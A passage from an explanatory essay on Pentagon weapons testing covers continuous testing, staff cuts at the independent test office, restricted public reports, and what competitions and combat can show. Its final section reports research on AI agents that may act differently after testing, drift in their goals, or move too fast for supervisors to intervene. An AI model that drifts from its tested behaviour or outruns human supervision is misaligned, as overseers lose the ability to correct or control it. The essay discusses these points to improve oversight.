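Testers can deal with small changes through the pipeline and save full operational tests for large ones. But small risks accumulate. If each weekly update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that the pipeline misses, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is

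1 − 0.98^52 = 65%

An operational test every 13 weeks would give testers four chances a year to find such faults, whereas a rule that required a test only after a large change might give them none.

The guidebook acknowledges that testers have to report quickly without making their conclusions less credible. Two groups can share runs and logs and still analyse the data independently. Independence is at greater risk when the people responsible for delivering the system on time also choose which runs count as evidence or rewrite the conclusions. A separate operational tester can guard against this by choosing some of the test conditions, keeping the withheld data and reporting to someone other than the programme manager.

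DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for greatly reducing or eliminating the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. The office wants to evaluate systems using data from all three and from early use in the field. It also supports statistical methods for combining independent test events, and plans to work with its partners to overhaul the department's test policies and manuals. An important question is whether the new rules will merge only the test events or also the judgements based on them.

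The Pentagon has been slow to write continuous testing into policy. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including involving testers in acquisition strategies and requiring repeated testing with regular user input. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to a letter from two members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The guidebook itself warns that current policy doesn't always support continuous testing and that plans to integrate the stages with operator training may be optimistic.

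The guidebook also leaves its case studies of land, sea, air, space and swarm systems to a later edition. The public examples in earlier sections each cover only part of the process. For instance, the XQ-58A programme published a hazard analysis, and the Stryker study pooled reliability data. Neither measured whether a programme that used the whole continuum fielded a better system or did so sooner.

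### Cuts to the independent test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The office reviews the services' test plans and results but doesn't run most tests itself. It reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress, so a programme manager can't overrule it.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop work that the law didn't require or that duplicated other work. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth said the changes would save a projected $300 million a year and make the armed forces more efficient and lethal.

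GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026 and that its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

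The workload still rose, from about 2.1 programmes per civilian post before the cut (265 programmes and 126 posts) to 3.8 after it (173 programmes and 45 posts). A table in the GAO report adds up to only 89 posts before the cut, which would make the earlier figure 3.0. Neither ratio includes the lost contractors. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise and that there was a shortage of electronic warfare specialists.

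The loss of contractors also made it harder to combine evidence, because testers can't pool earlier results with new ones if they can't retrieve them. The Institute for Defense Analyses managed the office's central collection of raw test data, and staff had no access to it for about two months, according to the letter from Congress. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository.

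The fastest programmes receive the least oversight. By February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a shortened route for prototypes and rapid fielding. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests that the law would otherwise require.

In November 2025, Hegseth defended a wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." There is a reasonable case for this. If crews currently clear mines by hand, a mediocre vehicle delivered this year could save more lives than an excellent one delivered in five years. But crews can work around a weakness only if someone has told them about it. Officials could release the survey vehicle quickly with a warning that it misses plastic-cased mines, but they would need testing to find that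 weakness.

GAO concluded that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. It warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though Military Times noted that GAO had not confirmed any such case.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Congress then required the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the department was not meeting that requirement. They asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and produce the analysis behind them, which they said Congress had not received as of May.

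### Restricted access to test reports

Warren and Norcross also objected to the removal of DOT&E's annual reports from its public website by July 31, 2026. The reports were unclassified, but readers now need a Defense Department access card to open them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports.

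That concern is plausible, since a program can now search years of reports and connect faults that look minor individually. But it is a stronger argument for restricting future reports than old ones, which adversaries have had years to copy. If the director sends Congress a restricted version of a report, the law also requires an unclassified version that needs no special handling.

Critics see the removal as part of a wider reduction in oversight. Gabe Murphy, of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Military Times that Congress would have less information when deciding how to buy weapons. Without public reports, outsiders also lose a way to check manufacturers' announcements, which may leave out failed attempts, as the announcement about the X-62A's intercepts did.

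### Competitions, exercises and combat

The Pentagon also wants to test systems in contests and in use. Its January 2026 AI strategy includes "Swarm Forge", a competitive programme to discover, test and expand new ways of fighting with AI (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth followed this on September 30 with Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under an Autonomous Warfare Command.

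In an October 19 letter quoted by MeriTalk, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They said they would not declare systems ready on paper, because commanders must be able to use them in combat. They did not specify in the letter when operational testing would begin.

The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander by January 7. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

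A competition is good evidence of which of two systems did better under the same conditions, but weaker evidence of which is better overall. Suppose two drones each make 20 attempts at a task, and their true success rates are 80% and 70%. The better drone has a 71% chance of winning, the worse one has an 18% chance, and otherwise they tie. Each would need about 100 attempts for the better drone to win 95% of the time. The winner's score also tends to overstate its true success rate, for the same reason that the best of the 20 classifiers looked better than it was. Buyers should test the winner again before relying on its score.

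Competitors can also prepare for the specific test course. A drone may win on a desert range because its software suits desert light, in which case a commander in the Pacific would learn little from the result. Project Agincourt would let regional commanders choose different mixes of systems. That makes sense if each commander has evidence from conditions similar to their own, but it leaves fewer trials for each operating profile.

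Exercises add an opposing side that can surprise the crews, but they provide few trials. Safety rules also restrict what the opposing side can do, and an umpire may have to decide whether a simulated shot would have hit.

Only combat provides a real enemy who is trying to win, so it is the best evidence about how a system copes with current enemy tactics. But commanders may send a new drone only where they expect it to succeed, which makes its record look better than it would in general use. The record can also become out of date when the enemy changes tactics.

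Missing records can create an even larger error. Suppose commanders launch 100 drones and receive complete records from 60, of which 54 succeeded. The success rate appears to be 90%, but the true rate is 54% if the other 40 all failed and 94% if they all succeeded. Drones without complete records are more likely to have failed than the others, since the enemy may have shot them down or jammed them.

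Combat also exposes people to a fault before testers have measured how often it occurs, so it is a poor substitute for earlier tests, although combat results can correct their findings. Units could make those results much more useful by recording every launch, including losses, with the software version, the conditions and the assigned mission. Analysts could then compare them with the competition and exercise results, which they could not do if units recorded only successes.

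### Approvals that expire

Some systems change even when nobody updates them. In June 2026, the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues examine how to test such agents, which pursue goals over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and remember earlier work. After a week of adding observations to its memory, an agent may act differently than it did when it passed the test.

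One paper identifies eight assumptions behind established test methods, in four groups. Testers assume that they can specify the system's possible behaviour and inputs, that the system stays stable, that results for its parts still hold when the parts are combined, and that people can supervise the system. All eight assumptions are less reliable for AI agents. An agent may use tools or other agents that the test did not include, and it can work too fast for a supervisor to intervene.

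The test results may still be accurate, but they become weaker evidence about the system in use. Richard and colleagues propose that officials keep revisiting the decision to field an agent. Testers would introduce the system in stages, monitor its behaviour, look for shifts in its goals and periodically remeasure its performance. These proposals come from a review of documented practices, invented scenarios and expert interviews, so they still need trials in a real programme. The researchers also leave open how to test whether people can supervise such agents, which they consider a priority for later research.

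The same approach could apply to a physical machine with a memory. If the survey vehicle uses maps from past surveys to decide where to look again, one wrong map could affect all its later missions. Officials might let its approval expire after twenty surveys unless testers repeat a fixed set of cases with the current memory or the crew resets that memory. They would also name the person who must stop the vehicle from operating if neither has happened.
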